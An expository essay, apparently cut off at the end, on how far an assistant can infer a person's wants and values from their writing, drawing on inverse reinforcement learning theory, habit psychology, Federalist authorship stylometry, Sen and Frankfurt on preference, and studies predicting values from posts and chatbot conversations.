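- The author wants to be inconsiderate but always picks the option that is worst by their own standards.

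Every reward function fits every behaviour, because there is always a planner that turns the one into the other. Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof of this trivial. It uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

Observing more situations helped to separate brevity from considerateness, but it can't separate the considerate author from the perverse one. The perverse author has the reward function −2C and a logistic rule with its sign reversed, so that choices with lower rewards are more likely. This author writes short emails with probability 0.88 and short condolence letters with probability 0.12, exactly as the considerate author does, and the two would also match in every other situation. However, an assistant that adopted the reward function −2C without the reversed rule would try to write the cruellest letter it could.

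Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out these ones, even if they seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, a standard way to make Occam's razor precise. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can generate it by running the planner on the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A planner that always produces the observed behaviour, paired with a reward of zero, is almost as simple as that limit allows.

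A pair that most people would find reasonable must contain more, since it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable account of those people would have to state how large the effect is and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Behaviour alone does not determine that account, since people disagree about which choices are rational.

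The claim that reasonable pairs are more complex is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. The perverse author is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Two minus signs turn a considerate author with a sensible planner into an inconsiderate one with a perverse planner. The two descriptions are therefore about equally simple, at least in any ordinary programming language, so comparing their simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

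People still infer one another's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply them. No sensible reader would suspect that whoever wrote the four emails was trying to be rude and failing. A missing greeting is harder to interpret. The writer may think greetings are a waste of time, or may like them but forget them under pressure. Both explanations are ordinary, and whether an assistant should add a greeting depends on which is right.

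### Why unlimited data would not settle it

A larger sample may not be enough to reveal what a person wants. In "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" problem and thinks it remains wide open.

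For the person who wrote the emails, such a table would include every condolence letter they might ever write. Suppose they would write three lines at eleven at night after a bad day, but a page after a night's sleep. The table predicts both letters perfectly without marking either as the one they want. It also contains their answer to "Which of these do you stand by?", which is surely relevant. But answering a question is also behaviour, and the answer can be mistaken too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

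Christiano argues that accurately predicting what a person would write is enough for an assistant to write as well as they do, but that to do better, it needs to know which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to drop. That takes a model of the person's mistakes, and so "the error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Making predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve a model, doesn't provide one, because a perfectly accurate model reproduces the mistakes too. Since the argument already assumes perfect prediction, it still applies to more capable language models.

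Most existing error models are simple. The logistic rule, for example, treats mistakes as random slips that become rarer as their consequences get worse. This is reasonable for typing errors. But if someone leaves out the greeting in every email because they never think of it, under this rule the omission counts as evidence that they prefer emails without greetings, and each repetition strengthens that evidence. Christiano doubts that a proper account of human error would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. This is a judgement rather than a proof, but collecting more emails doesn't remove the need for such an account.

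### Varying the situations

Amin and Singh accept that observing an agent in one situation may not identify its reward function, but argue that observing it in several well-chosen situations can. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first concerns only how the reward function is written, since adding the same constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change the preferences it represents. They also put constant rewards in this category and don't fault a method for getting them wrong, because an agent who cares about nothing may behave in any way. The second kind arises when an experiment isn't informative enough, and better experiments can reduce it.

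They illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is slightly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it when doing so adds no steps. When the walls are moved, the agent's route in one maze shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, which shows roughly how much x is worth compared with y, much as the condolence letter shows how considerateness compares with brevity.

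An experimenter who could arrange the situations freely would need few of them. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first finds the best and worst states, then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on those two. Adjusting the odds until the agent switches measures every reward to any desired precision, and the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. By contrast, in simulated mazes of 100 squares where the highest reward was 10, the best result from any single maze was off by more than 5 on a square.

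These results assume an agent that behaves optimally, so they do not answer Armstrong and Mindermann. They also require an experimenter who chooses the situations, and nobody chose the four emails to be informative. With only a handful of texts from one register, the reply does not help decide between 2B and 2C. But it does imply that a designer who can ask a user for five texts should ask for different kinds, such as an office email, a letter to a friend and a complaint, even though five office emails would probably produce a better imitation of office email.

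The user can also explain why they write as they do. *Masked IRL* (2025), a method for teaching robots, combines demonstrations with spoken or written instructions, because many reward functions fit a single demonstration and a varied set of demonstrations is hard to collect. It treats neither source as sufficient alone, and uses the demonstrations to clarify vague instructions. If the person who wrote the emails said "I keep these short because everyone is busy", that sentence would do more to separate the candidates than a hundred more emails. It might be wrong about the person's real reasons, but it is at least evidence for distinguishing a from b.

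### Assumptions from outside the sample

Another reply is that observers always start with some assumptions. Rawat and Rust mention a study in which researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed about their own chances from where they aimed their serves. This worked because the researchers could safely assume that servers want to win the game. For the same purpose, economists often assume the reward of one action in each state, and behaviour then determines the other rewards. Rawat and Rust call that assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the estimates still fit the data perfectly but may give false predictions.

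A language model has learned plenty of such background knowledge from human writing, for example that few people want to hurt a grieving neighbour, that people type less on phones and that employers set rules for email. This is enough to rule out the perverse author and makes a warm condolence letter a good guess.

The difficulty is that the model's guess about a person can come entirely from its assumptions about people in general. Suppose a model begins 80% confident that a typical writer has the reward function 2C, and gives 2B the other 20%. Four short office emails are equally likely under both, so the model ends at 80%, and four hundred such emails would leave it there too. It may well be right about the letter, but it would reach the same conclusion about anyone who sent such emails, because only its starting assumption favors one reward function over the other.

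### Narrow and ambitious aims

With a few samples, the strongest reply is that an assistant often doesn't need to know which explanation is right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) states the exact condition. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the result to be computed from it. The data are sufficient if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. In the example, this condition holds for the next office email, because 2B, 2C and B + C all make a short email the better choice, with probability 0.88. It fails for the condolence letter. Ambiguity in the reward function is harmful only when the candidate functions give different results for the task at hand.

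This explains how inverse reinforcement learning can be useful in practice despite the theory. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24% without needing to identify the travellers' broader goals. Christiano also makes an exception for narrow domains, in which people act fairly rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. He thinks the approach can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

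In another essay, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, published on Arbital, Christiano describes two goals for a system that learns what someone wants. An ambitious learner finds out the person's preferences about long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. A narrow learner finds out what the person is trying to do now, such as get an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct what the person would recognise as errors, but it does not replace their short-term goals with better routes to their deeper ones.

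Most email assistants need only the narrow kind. Christiano argues that this could achieve more than it seems to, because a system that understood someone's immediate aims could help them think more clearly and so work out their larger aims themselves. He admits it is unclear whether anything less than the ambitious kind would be enough for machines that plan much better than people do. Four office emails are far too little evidence for the ambitious kind. They don't cover all of the narrow kind either, because they don't reveal immediate aims such as comforting a neighbour.

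A narrow learner therefore has to recognise when its samples don't provide enough information to handle a request. One way is to keep all the candidate reward functions instead of choosing one. Bou and colleagues do this for language models by computing a probability distribution over the weights in a reward function. The spread of the distribution shows how much uncertainty remains given the data, and high uncertainty about a particular output can indicate that the prompt is unfamiliar.

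Their method has a weakness in the case of the four emails, however. It treats the weights as independent of one another to keep the calculation manageable. Office emails fix only the sum of a and b, but with enough of them, confidence in each separate weight would grow under this approximation, and the estimate would settle on B + C. A distribution that included the dependence between the weights would stay uncertain. With equal belief in 2B, 2C and B + C, it would give a probability of 0.88 for a short office email and 0.50 for a short condolence letter, which is a good reason to write the email and ask the user about the letter.

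## The view that writing shows habit rather than wants

A person may write short emails because they value brevity, want to be considerate or follow custom. The short emails may also be only a habit left over from a former employer's rule, and no longer serve any aim. In that case, a model could predict every email the person will ever send and still be wrong about which emails they would like to send.

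### How psychologists test for habit

The standard test for habit is outcome devaluation, which makes the result of an action worthless and checks whether the action persists. In the animal version, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Experimenters then let it eat its fill of that food, or pair the food with an injection that makes the rat ill, and return it to the lever. A rat that presses to get the food should stop. If it continues, the lever itself is probably triggering the response. The rat usually gets no food at this stage, so it can't learn from tasting the food that it no longer wants it. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial on habit research, traces the first demonstrations of habit to studies of this kind, in which extensively trained animals kept responding after the reward had lost its value.

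The effect is much harder to produce in people. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, count only one laboratory study in which long training made people insensitive to devaluation, and two larger studies failed to replicate it. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, extra repetition also made no difference to the test results, although participants reported that their responses had become more automatic. This may be because human habits need weeks or months of repetition before they grow measurably stronger. Most people have been writing email for years, so email may be a better place to look for habits than a laboratory task.

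### Strengthening by repetition

Psychologists disagree about what strengthens a habit. One account is that people become more likely to repeat an action in situations where it was rewarded. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed an alternative in "Habits without Values", which Nebe and colleagues describe as the view that habit strength depends on how often a person has performed an action, regardless of the action's value. In a separate chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace the idea to early psychologists such as William James.

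A simple rule of this kind updates the strength h of a habit each time the situation occurs:

h_new = h + k(a − h)

Here a is 1 if the person performs the action and 0 if not, and k is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The rule does not include reward. With k at 0.05 and h starting at 0, fifty emails without a greeting bring h, the strength of the habit, to 0.92. When the writer leaves the employer who required this, h does not change, and each further email without a greeting raises it. Only emails with greetings lower h, and it would take about fourteen of them to halve it. A reward-based rule would replace a with the reward r, so the tendency would fade once the employer's approval stopped, even if the writer kept leaving out greetings.

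If someone leaves out the greeting in a steady share of emails, the habit strength h settles near that share. A language model that learns to predict the emails estimates the same number. Under this rule, a perfect imitation would accurately measure habit strength but not reward. A writer who considers each greeting and usually decides against it could produce the same share, and the model's estimate would be identical.

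Nebe and colleagues tested the role of repetition with two new tasks. In one, they varied the value of the options separately from how often participants chose them in training. In the other, they told participants what to choose and gave no rewards. More frequent choices in training led to stronger habits in the test, which suggests that habits can form without external reward. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* likewise describes a tendency to repeat actions that does not depend directly on past rewards. But the habits that Nebe and colleagues measured showed no association with participants' reports of their habits in daily life, so it is still a guess that these findings apply to how someone writes email.

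### Testing the email writer

Suppose a manager tells someone who writes short emails that colleagues dislike them. If the next emails are longer, the writer was probably being brief to please the colleagues. If nothing changes, habit is one explanation, but the writer may have had another reason for being brief that the manager's news doesn't affect, such as clearing the inbox by noon. Experimenters who test a rat for habit by devaluing its reward avoid this problem because they chose the reward. With emails, the test depends on a guess about what the writer wants.

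The result also depends on how strongly the reward is devalued. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue prompts an action associated with a particular reward. Weak devaluation, such as letting participants eat their fill, did not change these responses, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted them. A writer of short emails might therefore keep sending them after a colleague's mild remark, but switch to longer ones at once after a formal complaint. The switch would not prove that the short emails had never been a habit, since a strong enough reason can override one.

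Time pressure would make the test more informative. Nebe and colleagues cite evidence that people cannot overrule a habitual response within about 600 milliseconds. An email takes longer than that to write, but people may well start one within that time. If the writer believes the complaint, sincerely intends to add greetings and does so on quiet mornings, but leaves them out whenever six messages arrive at once, then leaving them out is very probably an unwanted habit.

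A model given only the four original emails has no such evidence, because they all predate the complaint. If it just copies them, it will also keep writing short emails after colleagues object, unless someone tells it about the objection. This would happen even if the author had been brief only for the colleagues' sake and would have changed immediately.

### The small words that identify an author

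Habit probably has the most influence on choices too small to think about, such as whether to write "on" or "upon". These choices are also unusually useful for identifying authors. The classic example is the *Federalist* papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. For 12 of the essays, it was disputed whether Hamilton or Madison was the author. Their writing is hard to tell apart because both had mastered the same complicated, oratorical style. Sentences averaged 34.55 words in Hamilton's undisputed papers and 34.59 in Madison's.

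Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, settled whether Hamilton or Madison wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers by counting words. They avoided words like "war", whose frequency depends on the topic, and relied mainly on function words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which occur at fairly steady rates whatever the subject. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand.

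Under the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare events, a word that occurs λ times on average in texts of a certain length has a probability of e^(−λ) of not occurring at all. For "upon" in a 2,000-word essay, λ is 6 for Hamilton and 1/3 for Madison, so the probability of finding none is about 0.0025 and 0.72 respectively. An essay of that length without "upon" therefore favours Madison by nearly 290 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace preferred a formula that gives more cautious odds by letting an author's rate vary between essays, and they combined the evidence from 30 words. They attributed all 12 papers to Madison. Even for the most doubtful, No. 55, the odds were 80 to 1 after they had allowed for weaknesses in the method. To their surprise, very common words such as "to", "of" and "by" distinguished the two writers best.

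They chose function words because the topic hardly affects them, and did not argue that writers are unaware of them. Gill and Swartz (2011), in a statistical study of authorship, describe these words as indicators of an author's "unconscious stylistic preferences". This is plausible, since few people could say how often they write "by", let alone aim for a particular rate. But writers can change such words. Hamilton added a "whilst" to one of the disputed papers when he prepared a book edition of the essays, although the word was typical of Madison and not of him.

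An author may therefore be easiest to identify by the features of their writing they chose least deliberately. Hamilton and Madison shared an audience, a political goal and a style that each had worked to master, but how often they used "upon" still distinguished them. A model that learned Hamilton's rate would write more recognisably like him without having learned why he supported the Constitution. The two men's word habits also seem to have outlasted some of their opinions. Mosteller and Wallace's method worked on writings spread over a quarter of a century, although Hamilton and Madison both later took political positions that conflicted with their arguments in the essays.

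Hamilton may have liked "upon" or never thought about it, so we can't conclude that he would have preferred to write "on". Language models also learn much more than function words, including the opinions an author expresses. The *Federalist* case mainly weakens evidence from judges who find that an imitation closely resembles its author, as GPT-4 did in the tests of DITTO. The resemblance may come partly from features that reveal nothing about what the author wants.

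### Choosing, wanting and wanting to want

An economist could answer that "preference" just means a pattern in what someone chooses. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory takes choice as the basic concept and treats a preference ordering as a formal representation of choices. By that definition, someone who regularly leaves greetings out of emails prefers emails without them, whatever the cause.

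The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that people then use the same preference ordering for other purposes. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he lists four things the ordering is supposed to do: reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done and describe their behaviour. He asks, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" For the person who wrote the emails, the answer could easily be no. They leave greetings out and find them tedious to type, but they would get on better at work if they added them and believe that a polite person would. A model that learns only from the emails learns only that the person leaves greetings out.

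Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment shows that even a deliberate choice can be misleading about what someone enjoys. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of torture. If knowing that others are being tortured makes someone feel sick, their concern is sympathy. If the knowledge does not make them feel worse off, but they think the torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, their concern is commitment. Similarly, one person may write a long condolence letter because a neighbour's grief distresses them, and another because they believe the bereaved deserve a proper letter. The second may dread writing it and feel no better afterwards. Their letter is good evidence of what they value, but poor evidence of what they enjoy or would find easiest.

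Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that choices can't be judged consistent or inconsistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Suppose an email program suggests two sign-offs, "Best" and "Warm regards", and the writer picks "Best". When the program adds "Lots of love", the writer picks "Warm regards". No single ranking of the three explains both choices, but they make sense if the writer wants to be as warm as possible without using the warmest option offered. A model that treated the two choices as noise would miss that rule.

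Economists have since revised revealed preference theory. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, finds that the newer version partly escapes Sen's criticism, which still applies outside consumer choice and markets, especially where people have incomplete preferences. The economist's definition can still be used to predict which emails someone will send, but an assistant that uses the prediction to decide what its user would want is assuming more than the definition provides.

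The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack some desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves the person to act. In Frankfurt's best-known example, an unwilling addict wants to take a drug, also wants not to, and wants to act on the desire to abstain, but takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton, and *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of philosophy notes, extends the term to single actions that do not result from such volitions.

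The person who wrote the four emails might, on reflection, be embarrassed by them or stand by them, but might also never have thought about it. Such a writer is a wanton about greetings, even if they have firm views about honesty, because they have no endorsed preference about greetings yet for a model to discover. A confident claim that this writer "values directness" would be made up, however well the model imitated them.

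Habit may involve less wanting than addiction does. Frankfurt's addict wants the drug, whereas a cue can trigger a habitual opening line in an email without any desire for the result. People who wish they wrote differently may therefore feel no conflict while typing, and notice the habit only when they reread the email.

### From behaviour to mental state

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) describe this gap between behaviour and wants in machine learning. They imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and controls it by buying only small bags. The pantry learns that the owner finishes the Doritos quickly and orders larger and larger bags, which the owner eats and regrets. The pantry predicts very well what its owner will eat, but it fails at its purpose, which was to learn what the owner wants.

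They call this an inversion problem because the goal is to work backwards from behaviour to a mental state that the data do not record. They compare it to sonar, where a submarine commander needs physics to convert an echo's return time into a distance, and the calculation depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring mental states from behaviour requires a similar theory of how those states produce behaviour. Christiano reached much the same conclusion about human error, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan draw on psychology to suggest where behaviour is likely to mislead.

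The best evidence for this view comes from an audit of Facebook. Its Feed algorithm, which ranks posts by predicted engagement, placed posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers controlled for the user's interest in the content. When asked, users seemed to value both groups' posts equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not show the same pattern, and users choose friends more deliberately than they scroll through posts. In a laboratory experiment with a simplified recommender, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. So the gap between what people did and what they said they wanted appeared in their more automatic behaviour but not in their more deliberate choices.

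This means that the conditions in which someone writes matter. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, and they know of no algorithm for automating medical judgements that accounts for fatigue. Collections of emails rarely record whether the author was tired, either. If they did, a model could compare the messages someone wrote in the morning with those from late at night. If greetings appeared only in the morning, tiredness would explain their absence at night better than a dislike of politeness would.

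### What habits and revisions can still reveal

Many habits began as deliberate choices. Wood and colleagues describe habits as repetitions of behaviour that was often rewarded in the past. Research on mice in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* suggests how this could work. One dopamine signal strengthens repeated actions regardless of their value, but it cannot support reward-guided learning by itself. Together with a second signal that tracks reward, it helps make a learned response stable. If human writing habits form in a similar way, someone may still write short emails because they sensibly decided ten years ago that their busy colleagues needed them.

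Habits are therefore evidence of past aims in the situation where the person learned them, but they don't show that those aims are still current or that they were the writer's own. Participants whom Nebe and colleagues told what to choose also developed habits. Similarly, an employee who has obeyed a rule about short messages for years might develop a habit that reflects the employer's decision.

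Revisions should reveal more about what a writer wants than first drafts do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that some behaviours are less automatic than others. Clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it to the end or commenting on it, and they suggest looking for places where the two kinds of behaviour diverge. Drafting and revising probably differ in the same way. If someone types an email without a greeting, rereads it and adds "Hi Tom", the addition is better evidence of what they want than the original omission. A model could therefore learn more from a record of edits than from finished texts alone. Methods like DITTO could use such records, since they already accept demonstrations that the person has edited.

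Words left unchanged in revision are weaker evidence of what a writer wants than edits are, because the writer may not have noticed them. But editing can be habitual too. A former journalist may delete adjectives from every text, including a condolence letter that needed them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make the related point that giving more weight to deliberate behaviour reduces bias without removing it.

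Some people identify with their habits. *Habit and Identity*, a pair of psychological studies, starts from the idea that a habit feels like part of oneself when it relates to important goals or values. In the second study, participants rated how habitual each of 80 behaviours was and how well it reflected their true selves. One group also chose a reason for each behaviour from Schwartz's circle of ten values, while the other chose the time of day they would do it. The researchers expected the two ratings to correlate more strongly in the group that thought about values.

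Someone could therefore type three-line emails without thinking and still be proud of them. But the experiment's design also suggests that people may come to identify with a habit partly because someone asks them to explain it. A writer asked why their emails have no greetings might decide, for the first time, that leaving them out is a form of honesty. Finding out how often people stand by their own style would require evidence beyond their texts.

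Another weakness of asking people what they want is that they may flatter themselves. Most would rather describe themselves as warm than curt, so a writer might ask for friendly emails and then delete every pleasantry the assistant adds. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, but concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". A deliberate statement is therefore not necessarily more accurate than a habit. The writer's deletions are a reason to doubt the request for friendly emails, though the deletions may be automatic.

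Steps people take to control their own behaviour avoid some of these problems. The owner of the smart pantry bought small bags of Doritos before the machine arrived. This took more effort than giving a flattering answer, and its purpose was to restrain another action. Writers do similar things when they save a template that begins with a greeting, delay outgoing mail by ten minutes or keep a note on the screen that reads "be kinder". If the person who wrote the four emails had such a note, it would be better evidence of what they wanted than the emails.

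## How much of a person's values can be read from their writing

Researchers test how much a text reveals about its author by comparing what they infer from it with a separate measure of the person, usually a questionnaire. They can draw on content (the topics people raise and the opinions they state) or on form (such as pronouns, punctuation and sentence length). Four office emails contain plenty of form to imitate but hardly any content that bears on values. Most of the evidence, however, comes from content or from a mixture of content and form.

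### Word counts and personality

The largest body of evidence concerns personality. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) combined 31 samples with 85,724 people in total. The studies measured the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and agreeableness, and used a program to count words in categories such as negative emotion. When people described their own personalities, the strongest correlations between a trait and a word category were only 0.08 to 0.14. All 52 categories together explained 5.1% of the differences between people.

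The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2%. Suppose that someone uses a certain kind of word more than the median writer does. If both measures follow a bell curve, the probability that this person is also above the median on the trait is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. With r at 0, this gives 50%, the same as a coin toss. With r at 0.14, it gives 54%. Using all 52 categories is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23 and raises the figure to 57%. Differences this small can be useful for comparing large groups, but they say very little about the author of four emails.

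When other people rated the person's traits, the same word categories explained much more of the differences: 38.5%, which corresponds to 71% in the formula. One likely reason is that observers form their opinions partly from how someone talks or writes. If so, wording is a fairly good guide to the impression a person makes but a poor one to how they see themselves. A reader of the four emails and the author's colleagues might agree that the author is cold and still be wrong.

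### Values in essays and posts

The content of people's writing should reveal the most about their values when they write about those values directly. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, asked 767 people to spend at least six minutes describing the values that guide their lives, and another six describing their past week. Participants also rated 57 items in the Schwartz Value Survey. Software then grouped words that tended to occur together into 16 value themes, such as honesty, faith and work. It left out function words, so the results come from content.

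Some expected links appeared. For example, people who used more religious words scored higher on tradition and lower on self-direction. But most of the links explained only about 1% to 4% of the variation, even though the participants were trying to describe their values. Among 1,260 Facebook users who had taken the same survey, even fewer links appeared between their posts and their scores.

Boyd and colleagues blame the questionnaire for the weak correlation between survey scores and writing. One participant wrote about honesty, hard work and a positive attitude, yet had survey scores that, in the researchers' view, showed no strong or coherent values. The value themes in people's writing also correlated with 14 of the 27 themes in their accounts of their week, while the survey scores correlated with only six. The objection is reasonable because a weak correlation between two measures doesn't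 show which is at fault. However, the comparison favours text because the same word-counting method measured the themes in both sets of writing, so a parent who mentions their children in everything they write would raise both counts.

*Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020) presents a list of 1,068 words that refer to Schwartz's ten values. Both "safe" and "dangerous" count towards security, because the researchers assumed that people refer more often to what matters to them. In the essays that Boyd and colleagues had collected, word use correlated with survey scores for seven of the ten values, at 0.12 to 0.31. In Facebook posts, it did for six, at 0.10 to 0.16. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.31 would place a person in the correct half 60% of the time, and one of 0.10 would 53% of the time.

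References to power, security and conformity did not correlate with the matching survey scores in either set of texts. References to benevolence in the essays correlated with benevolence scores, but more strongly with conformity scores. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that people feel encouraged to express kindness, so those who like to meet expectations do it more. If so, a reader may infer benevolence from kind words when the writer mainly values conformity.

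A person's references to values also vary between samples of their writing. Among 1,235 bloggers who posted in both 2003 and 2004, the average correlation between a person's scores in the two years was 0.32, after adjusting for how often they used value words overall. Values are supposed to be fairly stable, so much of the change probably reflects what people happened to write about.

Ponizovskiy and colleagues then tested whether the texts could recover the order in which each person ranked the ten values. The average correlation between the text and survey rankings was 0.41 for the essays and 0.33 for Facebook. But most people rank benevolence high and power low, so the average ranking would fit almost anyone fairly well. When they removed the average ranking, the correlations fell to 0.20 and 0.10. In a study they cite for comparison, people described the values of someone close to them,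 and the correlation after the same correction was 0.66, so people evidently know a great deal about those close to them that a word count of Facebook posts misses.

Better methods can extract more information about a person's values from their writing. In *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features*, Silva, Lo and Lim (2020) studied the Facebook posts of 125 students in Singapore, about 3,000 posts per student. They tried to predict whether each student was in the upper or lower half of the group on each of five broad values. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random student from the upper half than to one from the lower half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

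Their best model scored 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the value, but it also used the interests and groups listed in students' profiles. With posts alone, their simpler models scored 0.70 to 0.75. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because Silva and colleagues compared different settings on the same 125 students. A commercial IBM product that inferred values from the posts scored only 0.47 to 0.59, and a model that used every standard word category did about as badly. Much of the improvement came from selecting a few categories and adding words from Singlish, the local variety of English.

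The selected categories mixed content, such as anger, health and religion, with form, such as "we", colons and quotation marks. The study therefore can't show how accurate the prediction would be from form alone. Even "we" may be a stylistic habit or a sign that the student was writing about their family.

Human readers disagree about content too. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people rate which of Schwartz's 19 values a set of posts on X expressed. Although everyone first completed a short training exercise, the average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20. This is a strict measure, because small differences in ratings can change the order of many values, but the raters did disagree. They agreed that a post about invisible disabilities expressed concern for equality and did not express tradition, but were divided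 on whether it expressed humility. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

Epstein and colleagues did not compare these judgements about posts with the writers' own values. But the judgements show why agreement with a human reader is a weak test of whether a model has understood a writer, since the reader may have read their own values into the text.

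### A month of messages to a chatbot

Word counts miss most of what a sentence means, so a language model should be able to infer more. Yun and colleagues tested this with 20 people recruited through personal and professional networks, with an average age of 23. The participants chatted with "Day", a companion that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions were to talk like a good friend and did not mention values. Over about a month, each person sent an average of 159 messages and covered some 110 topics, including burnout and rodeos.

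Participants also rated 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A language model then rated the same descriptions on each participant's behalf, using only the chats, and explained its ratings.

The model matched the participant's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Rolling a die for each item would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point on a third to a half of the items. Someone could guess better than the die without reading any chats. Most people endorse values like forming their own opinions, so always answering 5 on such items would come within one point of everyone who answered 4, 5 or 6.

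Yun and colleagues therefore also report weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, given how often each side uses each answer, and 1 when agreement is perfect. Large misses count more than small ones.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
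| Benevolence (caring) | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Power over resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Self-direction of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For self-direction of thought, the model's estimates were within one point about three-quarters of the time, but they barely distinguished one participant from another. Its estimates for humility were within one point less often but were much better at distinguishing who valued it more. The average kappa across all 19 values was about 0.25, so the chats contained some information about individuals, but not much.

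The study's most impressive figure is a rank correlation of about 0.58 between the model's answers and the participants'. Yun and colleagues treat this figure as descriptive and call it aggregated alignment at the level of values. It doesn't measure accuracy for one person. Suppose a model gave all 20 participants the same profile of a typical young adult, with independence and kindness near the top and power near the bottom. Its average score for each value could line up well with the participants' averages, even though the profile contained nothing specific to any of them. The correlation in the Facebook result fell from 0.33 to 0.10 once the average ranking was removed, which shows how large this effect can be.

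#### Silence and other errors

The model repeatedly mistook silence on a subject for indifference to it. One participant rated the security and stability of his country at 5, but the model answered 2 because the subject had never come up. After reading the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer and said, "I just don't think about it."

If a person never mentions a topic, that is little evidence of indifference unless someone who cared about it would probably have brought it up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of people who love nature would leave it out of four office emails, as would 99% of people who don't care about it. Its absence would then raise the odds of indifference by only about 1%. In a month of chats about daily life, the figures might be 40% and 80%, so its absence would double those odds. If the chats were mostly about work, the evidence would still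 be weak.

The model sometimes answered well even when a participant had not stated his view directly. It gave another participant a 5 for national security, matching his own rating, after connecting his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. But the same kind of reasoning led it to infer that a third participant cared little about wealth, partly because he had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch. It gave him a 2 for the importance of being wealthy, but his own rating was 5.

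In a disagreement that was harder to settle, a participant rated caring for nature at 5 and the model rated it at 2. She accepted the difference because nature mattered a great deal to her but she did little to help protect it. Her answer and the chats were both accurate, but the chats mainly described what she did. An assistant that inferred her values from them alone would probably ignore nature when planning a trip for her.

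#### Right style, wrong value

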